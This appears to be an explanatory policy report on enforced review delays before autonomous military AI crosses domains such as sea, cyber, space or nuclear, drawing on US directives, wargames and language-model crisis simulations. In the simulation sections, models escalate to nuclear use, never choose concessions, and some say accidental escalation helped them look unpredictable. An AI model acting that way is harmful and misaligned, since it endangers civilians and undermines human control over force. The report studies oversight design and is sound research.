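# Mandatory deliberation windows before autonomous military actions cross domain boundaries

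## What a deliberation window is and where it would apply

A deliberation window is an enforced minimum delay between an autonomous military system's proposal to act and the act, reserved for human review. A window at a domain boundary starts only when the proposed action would take an operation from one military setting into another, such as from the sea into cyberspace, or towards nuclear forces. Software can propose such a step to solve a local problem, and the opponent can see it as escalation, meaning an increase in the intensity or scope of the conflict. No known law or fielded system imposes exactly this delay, so the definition specifies something that would still have to be built.

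### Domains, and how one operation comes to span several

Militaries organise their operations by setting, or domain, usually land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, but the list varies. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design study for Brazil's armed forces, gives one list of five that merges air with space and adds the electromagnetic spectrum (the radio and radar frequencies that forces use and jam). Elsewhere it gives a list of seven, which keeps air and space apart and counts submarine warfare separately. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it can determine whether a delay that starts at domain boundaries applies. If air and space form one domain, an air force that jams a satellite has not crossed a boundary. A pilot who switches on a jammer over the battlefield may have crossed one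 without changing course if the electromagnetic spectrum is a domain. Whoever drafts the rule therefore has to specify in writing which domains it recognises.

A multi-domain operation combines forces or effects from several of these settings towards one aim. Most modern operations rely on several domains even before anyone considers widening the fight. A warship may find its targets with satellite images, share them over computer networks and shoot at aircraft. Such support does not count as a domain crossing, which is an action whose means, target or effects lie in a domain where commanders have not yet authorised the current operation to act. Jamming the other side's satellite causes harm in space, while receiving a satellite picture does not.

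Older autonomous weapons rarely raise the question. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot batteries, which can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot, but follow fixed if-then rules. A Phalanx can only shoot at an incoming missile or hold its fire.

Planning software can offer options in many domains. In the Brazilian design, a coordinating AI agent (a program that works through a task in repeated steps, using databases and other tools) splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents. When a threat appears, those agents can suggest turning a ship, rerouting aircraft, cutting off part of a computer network or changing the settings of electronic countermeasures. The design is still only a concept and its agents may only suggest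 actions, but it shows how crossings between domains would arise. Options from every domain appear in one list, and a program that ranks them by expected military effect does not account for the boundaries between domains unless someone designs it to.

Some software that works across domains is already in service. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) sorts publicly documented military AI by domain and puts several products, including the Pentagon's Project Maven, in a command-and-control group alongside the air, land and sea groups. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and treats the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

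### Three crossings

Suppose a frigate has orders to protect a convoy against missiles and aircraft. Its defence agent determines that a radar on the coast is guiding the missiles and proposes a cyberattack to blind it. Commanders have authorised fighting at sea and in the air above it. The proposal would cross domain boundaries in two ways, because the attack would be carried out through cyberspace and its target is on the opponent's land.

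In an air campaign, a planning agent might have to get forty aircraft past an air-defence network. It finds that the defenders depend on one communications satellite and proposes jamming the satellite's receiver during the raid, which would extend the operation from air into space. The same satellite may also carry orders for nuclear forces. Specialists call this sharing between conventional and nuclear forces entanglement, and the agent may have no data on it. The opponent could then interpret an hour of jamming meant to disrupt air defences as an attack on nuclear command.

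In the last, less obvious case, a cyber-defence agent traces an intrusion to servers in an enemy city, fails to block them, and proposes disabling the power grid that feeds them. The agent already has authority to act in cyberspace, where both its means and its target, the grid's control computers, are located. Only the effects are on land, where hospitals and water pumps would lose power along with the servers. A rule that checked only means and target would allow this proposal. The definition of a crossing therefore includes effects, even though they are the hardest of the three to predict.

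### The five parts

A designer has to specify what starts the window, its minimum length, who reviews the proposed action, what happens if nobody decides, and which component holds the action back in the meantime.

The trigger is the condition that starts the window. For the frigate, the proposal to attack the radar's network meets this condition, but shooting at missiles in flight does not, however many there are.

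The minimum length applies only to approval. If it is ten minutes, for example, a reviewer who approves after one minute still has to wait nine more, and can use that time to ask a question or withdraw the approval. A reviewer who rejects the attack ends the matter immediately. Starting the clock when the reviewer receives the proposal prevents transmission delays from shortening the window. If the clock started when the agent produced the proposal, a four-minute delay over a bad link would leave the reviewer only six of the ten minutes.

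The reviewer is the person or group with authority to approve the action. A frigate's captain may have the authority to order the guns to fire but not to approve a cyberattack on another country's territory, so the reviewer should be someone with authority in the domain the action would enter. The rule has to name that reviewer in advance, because otherwise the window could pass without anyone reviewing the action.

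If the window ends without a human decision, the expiry default determines whether the system cancels the action, holds it or carries it out. If the system cancels the action, the agent has to propose it again using current information. If the system holds it, the proposal stays open until someone answers, but approval may come after the radar has moved or the convoy has sailed out of range. If the system carries it out, silence counts as consent, and the window becomes a veto period, which is a different and weaker arrangement.

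The enforcement point is a component outside the proposing system that must release the action before it can go ahead. On the frigate, it might be a gateway between the ship's network and the unit that would launch the cyberattack. A timer inside the agent's own software would be a poor substitute, because a single fault or careless update could both cause the agent to misbehave and remove the delay. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which US forces depend. An enforcement point would probably conflict with that policy if the vendor controlled it, but not if the military did.

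### What the window is not

Communication latency, the time a message spends in transit, also separates a proposal from an act. But nobody reviews anything during that time, and its length varies with the state of the network. Engineers try to eliminate latency, whereas a deliberation window should remain however much the link improves.

Under a deliberation window, the air campaign's planning agent can jam a satellite once the window has ended and the reviewer has approved, whereas a ban on autonomous attacks against satellites would rule out the jamming no matter who approved it.

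A veto period is easy to confuse with a deliberation window because both put a fixed interval before the act. Suppose the cyber-defence agent proposes at 03:00 to disable the grid, the interval is ten minutes, and the duty officer has left the room. Under a veto period, the city loses power at 03:10 because nobody objected, while a window that cancels on expiry would leave the grid running because nobody approved. If instead the officer is at the desk and approves at 03:01, an ordinary approval gate, which needs a yes but sets no minimum time, would release the attack immediately, whereas the window would hold it until 03:10.

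These arrangements correspond to the usual terms for human control. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With humans out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop the action. A window that cancels the action or keeps it on hold when time runs out puts a human in the loop with a time limit, while a veto period leaves the human on the loop. On-the-loop supervision may offer little protection in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that it decays into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions.

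One weakness of this vocabulary is that people apply it to whole systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call labels such as "human-in-the-loop" vague. They give the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, which may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also says that people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A deliberation window avoids some of this confusion because it applies to a specific action. The frigate's agent can shoot down missiles with nobody in the loop and still have to wait before it acts on the radar's network.

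Advisory software is a harder case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that a system that advises commanders may shape a lethal decision without executing one. If an officer reads the agent's suggestion and personally orders the cyberattack, then under the definition used here there is still a machine proposal to delay, provided that the delay is enforced at the point where the attack leaves for its target. A timer on the agent's own commands would miss the attack because the officer gave the order.

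### Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomy in weapons rests on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time. The department issued a revised text in January 2023.

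The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires above all that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" in seconds or minutes. A commander can arguably meet the requirement well before any engagement, by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that the directive "lays out requirements" and does not prohibit the development of any particular system (Breaking Defense, 2023). A deliberation window would be consistent with the directive, but the directive does not require one.

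The 2023 directive also does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities. This gap matters particularly for domain crossings, because the frigate's attack on the radar and the attack on the power grid would both use such capabilities. Even if the directive stated a minimum time, it might not apply to either attack.

The text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the department, now also called the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed on 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and later public reporting doesn't make clear whether the department has issued it. Anyone designing to the directive can check the Pentagon's register of issuances before relying on the 2023 wording.

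It is hard to guess whether an update would favor delays. The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some officials would surely count a compulsory wait as one, although it slows the use of a system and not its fielding. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". A frigate's agent that acts in another command's domain without asking is a fair example of a system that does not. Another requirement is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor on the loop could meet that definition without a minimum deliberation time.

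### Neighbouring proposals

Several published proposals resemble a deliberation window, but none imposes a delay when an action crosses domains. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. A proposed battlefield circuit breaker would pause systems when fighting escalates, and irreversibility budgets would limit how many irreversible actions an agent may take. The human-approval gate of Braga and colleagues covers every recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems, whether or not it crosses a domain. Their test plan treats time to approval as a drawback of oversight, whereas a window would set a minimum for that time. The invented cases show what these proposals could miss. The cyberattack on the radar may kill nobody, so a delay on lethal engagements might not apply. Jamming the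 satellite for an hour leaves it intact, so it might not count against an irreversibility budget. A pause triggered by signs of escalation could come too late for the power grid if the blackout is itself the escalation.

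## Deciding whether a delay is warranted

The case for making an agent wait at a domain boundary is that automated systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. Reactions that make sense one at a time can add up to a conflict neither side wanted, and some of the results are permanent. A pause before the next move gives people a chance to notice a mistake or to tell the opponent what the move means.

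Each step can fail separately, and nobody has direct evidence for the whole chain. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds logical arguments both for and against the idea that AI makes nuclear crises more dangerous, and no empirical evidence to settle the question. A designer therefore has to judge how well supported each step is.

### Testing the four steps

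The speed problem is more serious for some systems than for others. In 2020, Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation sorted military AI by how quickly it makes decisions. Programs that counter cyberattacks and jamming work at machine speed, as do the systems on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rockets. Decision-support software usually works slowly enough for people to take part. By that division, the frigate's guns act too quickly for their crew to take part, but the agent that proposes a cyberattack on the coastal radar may not.

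People can also fall behind a slower system if the situation leaves them only minutes to decide. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* gives the example of software that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land where Poland meets Lithuania, and offers several responses. The commander must approve one but has no time to verify the warning, and will probably go along with the software. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* treats this as a smaller risk, on the grounds that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That is plausible for a president, but less reassuring about a duty officer defending a network overnight.

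Compounding reactions have a standard model in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law applies to military AI. Each of two players does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet if both attack, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Speed makes this harder to interrupt. Suppose each side's system takes ten seconds to answer an attack with a slightly heavier one. A commander who needs five minutes to understand what is happening will be thirty moves behind. If one of the systems has to wait ten minutes before entering a new domain, a fight at sea can still grow heavier, but that side cannot spread it to another domain during the wait.

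Waiting can do permanent harm, just as acting can, so the permanence of an action's effects does not by itself justify a delay. A frigate's autonomous agent might sink a ship by mistake, but the frigate might itself be sunk while the agent waits for approval. Reversible actions can also have irreversible results. A jammed satellite works again when the jamming stops, but the opponent may have put its nuclear forces on alert in the meantime. A delay makes the most sense when a wrong action would do lasting damage and a late one would not.

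The claim that a pause helps has some psychological and historical support. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate thought, and argues that speed pushes decision-makers towards the fast kind. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) give four reasons why no Cold War proxy conflict grew into a war between the great powers: decisions took hours, the two sides communicated directly, patrons had only loose control over their proxies, and both sides recognised nuclear red lines. Because these causes worked together, the historical record can't show how much the slower decisions achieved alone, but it does suggest that time helps more when the two sides can talk to each other.

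A ten-minute pause only delays escalation by ten minutes if the reviewer gets no new information and approves what they would have approved at the start. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly thinks that human oversight in general may only postpone escalation unless something can halt the systems on every side.

### The flash crash and trading halts

The usual example of machines compounding each other's reactions is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by more than 9% in five minutes, according to the Center, and the market lost about $1 trillion in value. It began with a large sale of E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency trading programs responded by passing the contracts rapidly back and forth, which drove the price down further. Technical faults made the crash worse, as did human investors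 who saw the fall and sold some of their holdings.

The Center blames the trading programs for most of the damage but concedes that the definitive cause "remains elusive". The crash therefore shows that compounding can happen among automated systems with real money at stake, but not how much of it they caused. The investors' behaviour weakens the case for adding human review, since they had a chance to think and chose to sell.

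A very short pause may have helped that day. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed, though one case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Five seconds was long enough for other buyers to appear, but far too short for a committee to meet.

US markets already had cruder halts. After the Black Monday crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced a rule that stops all trading when a major index moves too fast. After 2010, the markets added halts for individual stocks. The Center believes that such controls reassured investors and strengthened American finance, though it offers no measurements.

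Halts also give traders who see one coming a reason to sell before it starts, and that selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and studies have found it in some markets but not in others. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading when the main index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule that same week. Similarly, a military staff that knows a cyberattack will have to wait once the shooting starts might ask for it beforehand.

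The larger problem with the analogy is that nobody can stop both armies the way an exchange can stop every trader at once. The Center acknowledges this and proposes a battlefield circuit breaker that an international treaty would impose on all sides. A deliberation window is more modest because it binds only the side that adopts it, like a trader's private rule to wait at least ten minutes between deciding to sell and selling.

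A delay adopted by one participant would change almost nothing in a market of thousands, but it can matter in a conflict between two sides because each supplies half of the exchange. If the opponent's system only responds to what it receives, a side that stops sending new provocations ends the escalation without the other side's consent. If the opponent is following a plan of attack, the attacks continue and the side that waits absorbs them. The value of a one-sided delay therefore depends on whether the opponent is reacting or following a plan, which commanders often can't tell in the first few minutes.

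### Wargames with human players

Wargames, in which people play the commanders of opposing forces, are the nearest thing to an experiment on escalation between states. RAND, a US research organisation, ran one for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players represented China on one side and the United States and allies such as Japan on the other, in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems.

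In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, the United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. During joint exercises, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched. Then, following its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move whose purpose the American players could not understand. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The American players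 said afterwards that they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. Judging by the sequence of moves, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. Nobody on the American side understood the one-ship blockade. China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, but its opponents disagreed. Extra minutes would have helped only if someone had used them to ask what the other side was doing.

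The game is also poor evidence for putting the delay specifically at domain boundaries. The cyberattack on the carrier crossed domains and did little. The sinking of the submarine turned the standoff into a battle, but it happened at sea, where both sides were already operating. A window that started only at crossings might have delayed the cyberattack but not the sinking. This was a single game, and other players could have produced a different outcome.

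In RAND's comparison of the two sides, China left many decisions to machines while people crewed its ships and submarines. RAND considers this the most escalatory combination because machines make the surprising moves and people die in the response. Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines forward, which was less escalatory but left China with the initiative. A deliberation window would move a force towards the Japanese and American arrangement, and would likewise leave the initiative with its opponent.

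In a later set of games, knowing how far a rival had adopted AI had no statistically significant effect on the responses players chose in the opening round, though many theorists would have expected one. CSIS ran the two tabletop exercises in 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how far the rival had adopted AI. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated in every round. In the opening round each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and military.

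With only 29 players, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The games also varied what players knew about a rival's AI, whereas the argument for a delay concerns what happens when the AI itself acts quickly. Still, CSIS fairly complains that writers on "flash wars" had relied on literature reviews and illustrative games without testing their claims. The players' discussions support a delay more than the statistics do, because they show experienced people looking for time and a way to talk in a crisis. Players who did not know the extent of the rival's AI wanted more diplomatic contact, and some worried that automated warning systems would misread their own reconnaissance flights as preparation for war.

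### Simulated crises with language models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) also tested language models on command decisions, comparing players simulated by the models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The comparison is valuable because most later work has no human players.

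Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 matches totaling 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement, from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the options scores of up to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, but showed the models only verbal descriptions of them.

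Nine of the matches had no explicit deadline and twelve had one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a median peak level of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of the matches without a deadline and in every match with one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached a median peak of around 850 in both conditions. None of the models ever chose a concession. The opposing model de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which fits the claim that hostile moves tend to compound.

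Payne's deadlines set the turn on which the contest ended. They did not shorten the time for thinking, and the models went through the same stages of reasoning in both conditions. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the scenario. The result therefore doesn't prove that time pressure causes escalation or that a delay would prevent it. It might support a warning that an agent could start proposing more drastic actions if its instructions state that its chance to act is about to lapse.

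The simulation also occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more severe one, to represent an accident, and notified only that model. Accidents happened in 86% of matches. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two matches, both times through an accident, although the moves it had chosen were already extreme. In some matches, models wrote that an accident helped them by making them look unpredictable. A human reviewer who noticed a similar error during a pause could warn the opponent, which an agent built to win has no particular reason to do.

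The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), measures something simpler, the choices that models make in written scenarios. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences about the threat. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Across all eight models, almost all of these choices were threats, and each model chose to use the weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

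The inconsistency of the answers matters more for a deliberation window. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a planning agent behaved like this, the proposal a reviewer sees could depend partly on chance, and running the agent again during the window would be an easy way to check. Agreement between runs would not make the proposal safe, however. Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

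This evidence is of limited use for understanding fielded systems. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide data about language models and very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also suggest that the models' training data explains the escalation. The published literature on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve and has much less on how to back down or accept defeat, so models trained on it have few examples of restraint to draw on.

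That objection is less damaging to a domain rule, since the rule would delay proposals that come from machines. The difference between a test model and a military product is a more serious problem. Jensen and colleagues caution that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base models they tested. A Phalanx gun does not use a language model. The simulations show that some language models will propose extreme steps under some conditions, and that a small change in the conditions can matter a great deal. They cannot establish how often a frigate's agent would propose a dangerous crossing.

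These experiments also don't test whether a pause works, because no person reviewed any of the moves. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format did not include asking for more information or sending the opponent a private signal, the two things a reviewer would most likely do with ten extra minutes. A better experiment would give human reviewers the same machine proposals with and without an enforced wait, and compare what they approve.

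### Why treat domain crossings differently?

Even if delays are useful in general, putting them at the boundaries between domains requires a further argument. Four considerations favor putting them there, some more strongly than others.

An opponent may find it harder to interpret an action in a new domain. Navies have long experience of watching each other's ships, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement gave the Cold War rivals some shared expectations about dangerous encounters. Jamming a satellite for an hour has less precedent. But an action can also be unfamiliar without crossing domains. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that deception by uncrewed surface vessels, which would stay within the maritime domain, could be destabilising in the South China Sea.

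The case for a delay is stronger when conventional and nuclear forces are entangled. Horowitz notes that if they share command systems, a purely conventional war could put the nuclear forces at risk. He also argues that the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), the more likely it is to adopt risky automation or hair-trigger procedures.

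If the communications satellite that the air campaign plans to jam carries orders to nuclear forces, the opponent's leaders lose contact with some of those forces just as forty aircraft approach. They can't tell whether the aircraft are after the air defences or the missiles, and if they wait to find out, they might lose the ability to retaliate. CSIS describes a worse possibility, in which blinding a rival sets off a "dead hand" like the Soviet Perimeter system. By most accounts, Perimeter would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

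The purpose of a delay at this boundary is to find out what else the satellite does. An intelligence officer in another building may know, even if the planning agent does not. But if nobody on the attacking side knows, even a ten-hour delay will not provide the answer. CSIS therefore stresses the need to map a rival's networks in advance. Without that work, a reviewer can at most refuse the action because the risk is unknown.

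The chain of command can also require a delay. The frigate's captain may not know what the cyber command is already doing. If it is reading the radar network's traffic, disabling the network would destroy a source of intelligence. The people who know this need to hear about the proposal before it goes ahead, and consulting them takes time even when everybody agrees. This is the most ordinary reason for a delay, and it holds even if every fear about runaway escalation is exaggerated.

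Finally, an agent's model may be working outside the conditions it was trained for. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a system for detecting nuclear attacks on simulated data, because real examples barely exist. The same problem affects an agent that has to predict how a nuclear power will react to the jamming of its satellites. CSIS sees some benefit in this scarcity, since a model that learns from past data would treat war as rare and so be slow to conclude that one is starting. That may reduce false alarms about what the opponent is doing, but it would also lead an agent judging its own proposal to underestimate the chance that jamming a satellite would start a war.

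### Routine crossings

An officer could object that military actions cross domain boundaries all the time. US plans for future wars aim to coordinate effects across domains, and in CSIS's scenario, even a strike that the attacker called limited coincided with jamming and cyber intrusions. If every crossing triggered a deliberation window, reviewers would be constantly interrupted by routine requests and would learn to approve them without reading.

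The definition of a domain crossing partly addresses this because it excludes actions that commanders have already authorised. If the orders for an air campaign include jamming a particular satellite, jamming it does not start a deliberation window. The delay applies when an agent finds a new target in a new domain during the operation, which should be rarer.

The objection is partly right. Commanders who dislike the delay could authorise every domain at the outset, so that the rule never applied. The RAND game also suggests that the worst step may come in a domain where fighting is already under way. A domain boundary is a rough proxy for danger, but software and officers can often recognise it in advance, whereas a rule that starts a window for "escalatory" actions would require someone to predict the opponent's reaction every time.

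### Decision speed and weapon speed

The most practical objection is that a delay helps only where the pace of events depends on decision speed (how long a side takes to choose an action) rather than weapon speed (how long the physical or electronic effect takes to arrive). If a missile will hit a frigate in ninety seconds, a ten-minute window leaves no time to defend it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation makes the same point about cyber and electronic defence, where it thinks human involvement would cause critical delays.

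The time available for review is the time until the threatened harm arrives, minus the time the agent needs to detect the threat and propose an action, and minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose the missile battery on the coast can fire again in 25 minutes, the agent needs one minute, and the cyberattack on the radar takes nine minutes to work. That leaves 15 minutes, enough for a ten-minute window. If the battery can fire again in 12 minutes, only two minutes remain, and the ten-minute window would expose the convoy to another salvo.

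Horowitz observes that AI could lengthen the time available for a decision as well as shorten it. Algorithms that recognise a launch sooner would give leaders longer to think about their response, so a force with better sensors can accept a longer delay. He also warns that states fearing they will lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned nuclear decision have an incentive to delegate launch authority in advance, or to launch on the first warning of an attack. A badly placed delay could make rapid defeat more likely, which would add to that fear and increase the nuclear risk the delay was supposed to reduce.

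The objection therefore rules out the window for some actions but not others. Planners prepare the satellite jamming before the raid's aircraft take off, so decision speed sets the pace and the review does little harm. There is no time for a review before shooting at missiles in flight. The proposal to attack the power grid can wait, even though it looks like a case of weapon speed because the intrusion it answers is moving through the network at machine speed. The duty officer can stop the intruder without blacking out a city by disconnecting the affected computers at once.

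## Learning from approval delays in cyber and nuclear operations

The United States has made its own forces wait before consequential steps in cyber and nuclear operations, though no military has published a trial of a deliberation window. From 2012 to 2018, a presidential directive required many proposed cyberattacks to go through a review by several government departments. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union took some of their nuclear weapons off alert, so that crews would need hours or days of physical work to launch them. Both cases show how officials behave when a rule slows them down, but they don't show how a delay would work on an AI agent, because people proposed the actions.

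### Presidential approval under PPD-20

Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in 2012. It was secret until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it the following year. The directive required presidential approval for any cyber operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which included deaths, major damage to property, serious harm to the economy or to foreign policy, and significant retaliation against the United States. An operation that caused no damage could therefore still need the president's approval if it was likely to provoke significant retaliation.

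The head of the department proposing the operation judged whether it met this test. Giving that official the decision weakens any trigger, because an official who expects a refusal has a reason to rate the risk as low. A plan to disable a city's power grid would surely have gone to the president. The frigate's attack on the coastal radar might not have, depending on how the defense secretary's staff rated the chance of retaliation.

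Operations below that threshold also needed agreement from other parts of government. Planners had to coordinate with the State Department, the intelligence agencies and others, and with the senior intelligence officer in each country where they expected effects. They generally needed those countries' consent too, except for self-defence and military actions the president had approved. Policy disputes started in a working group and could rise through three levels of committee, the highest made up of cabinet members.

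The directive required approval but set no minimum or maximum time for it, so the delay was a by-product of how many people had to agree. If one department kept objecting, no deadline forced a decision.

Commanders could avoid the review by using cyberattacks that were already part of a military action the president had approved, provided they had coordinated them beforehand. The directive also did not cover traditional electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A frigate could have jammed the coastal radar without review but would have needed review to hack it, even if the opponent lost the radar for the same hour either way. The directive would not have covered the air campaign's plan to jam a satellite either.

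The emergency exemption was much tighter. It let the defense secretary and other department heads act against an imminent threat or ongoing attack without waiting for the president's approval, but only if ordinary network defence would not be enough. The action had to be defensive, non-lethal and limited to what the threat required. It also had to be unlikely to have significant consequences, so the defense secretary could not have used the exemption to black out a city, even to stop a fast-spreading intrusion.

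### Delegation under NSPM-13

Donald Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018, as CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* reported. Critics had complained that the directive's review delayed operations unnecessarily, while supporters valued it as a way to think through the repercussions of an attack. Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials and the press.

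Accounts of the Trump-era cyber memorandum disagree about how much authority it delegated. The Pentagon's general counsel said it let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, according to MeriTalk. Potomac Officers Club's *Biden Administration Reviewing Trump-Era Cyber Memorandum*, which relays CyberScoop's reporting, describes the memorandum as giving the Pentagon blanket authority and ending the requirement that the president approve operations outside US networks. A White House source in that account called the delegation overly broad. Congress could not settle the question at first because it had to wait more than 17 months to see the memorandum. After reading it, Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had pressed for access, said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

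*The Pentagon Has Prepared a Cyberattack Against Russia*, a press article reposted on the blog Little Green Footballs and so a weaker source, describes planners gaining access to potential targets' computers in advance. If that is right, the final approval covers only the last step, after the force has already entered the opponent's network. An opponent who discovers the intrusion may not be able to tell preparation from attack. A deliberation window that starts at the moment of attack would come too late to prevent that misunderstanding.

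Officials praised the change. In 2019 the government's chief information security officer said the new process was much quicker and had brought "operational success" (WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*). The senior civilian on Army Cyber Command's offensive team also approved (i360Gov's *Trump’s looser reins on offensive cyber get positive reviews from Army*). The most specific claim comes from the leaders of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber policy. They wrote in their *Letter to Joseph R. Biden, President of the United States* that the new policies were "reportedly used with great effect" to limit Russian interference in the 2018 and 2020 elections.

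Approvals plausibly became faster under NSPM-13, since fewer people had to agree. The claim that faster approval made operations more successful is harder to accept on the public evidence. Those who make it ran the new process, worked under it or wanted to keep it, and no public figures compare review times before and after 2018. Other things changed that year. Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May, and in August Congress affirmed the military's authority to conduct clandestine cyber operations. To show that the old delay did harm, someone would have to identify an operation that worked under NSPM-13 but would have come too late under PPD-20.

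Critics' fears about the change are no better documented. They expected adversaries to respond in kind, with each side's attacks becoming more damaging. Borghard and Lonergan doubted this in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*. They argued that a victim needs time to work out who attacked it and may have no tool ready for a suitable target, because each serious cyberattack requires its own access and code. They thought that even an attack on a power grid would create less pressure to escalate than bombs would. If cyber conflict did escalate, they thought American superiority in conventional forces would help keep it in cyberspace, though they conceded that this superiority might also push adversaries towards other unconventional responses.

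Their argument depends on cyberattacks being slow to prepare, and an agent that could find its own way into a network and write its own tools would remove much of that natural delay. They also proposed standing rules of engagement, which would settle in advance when Cyber Command could act and what it had to consider. This form of pre-authorisation lets the discussion happen before a crisis, but it helps only with situations the drafters thought of.

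### Revisions up to 2026

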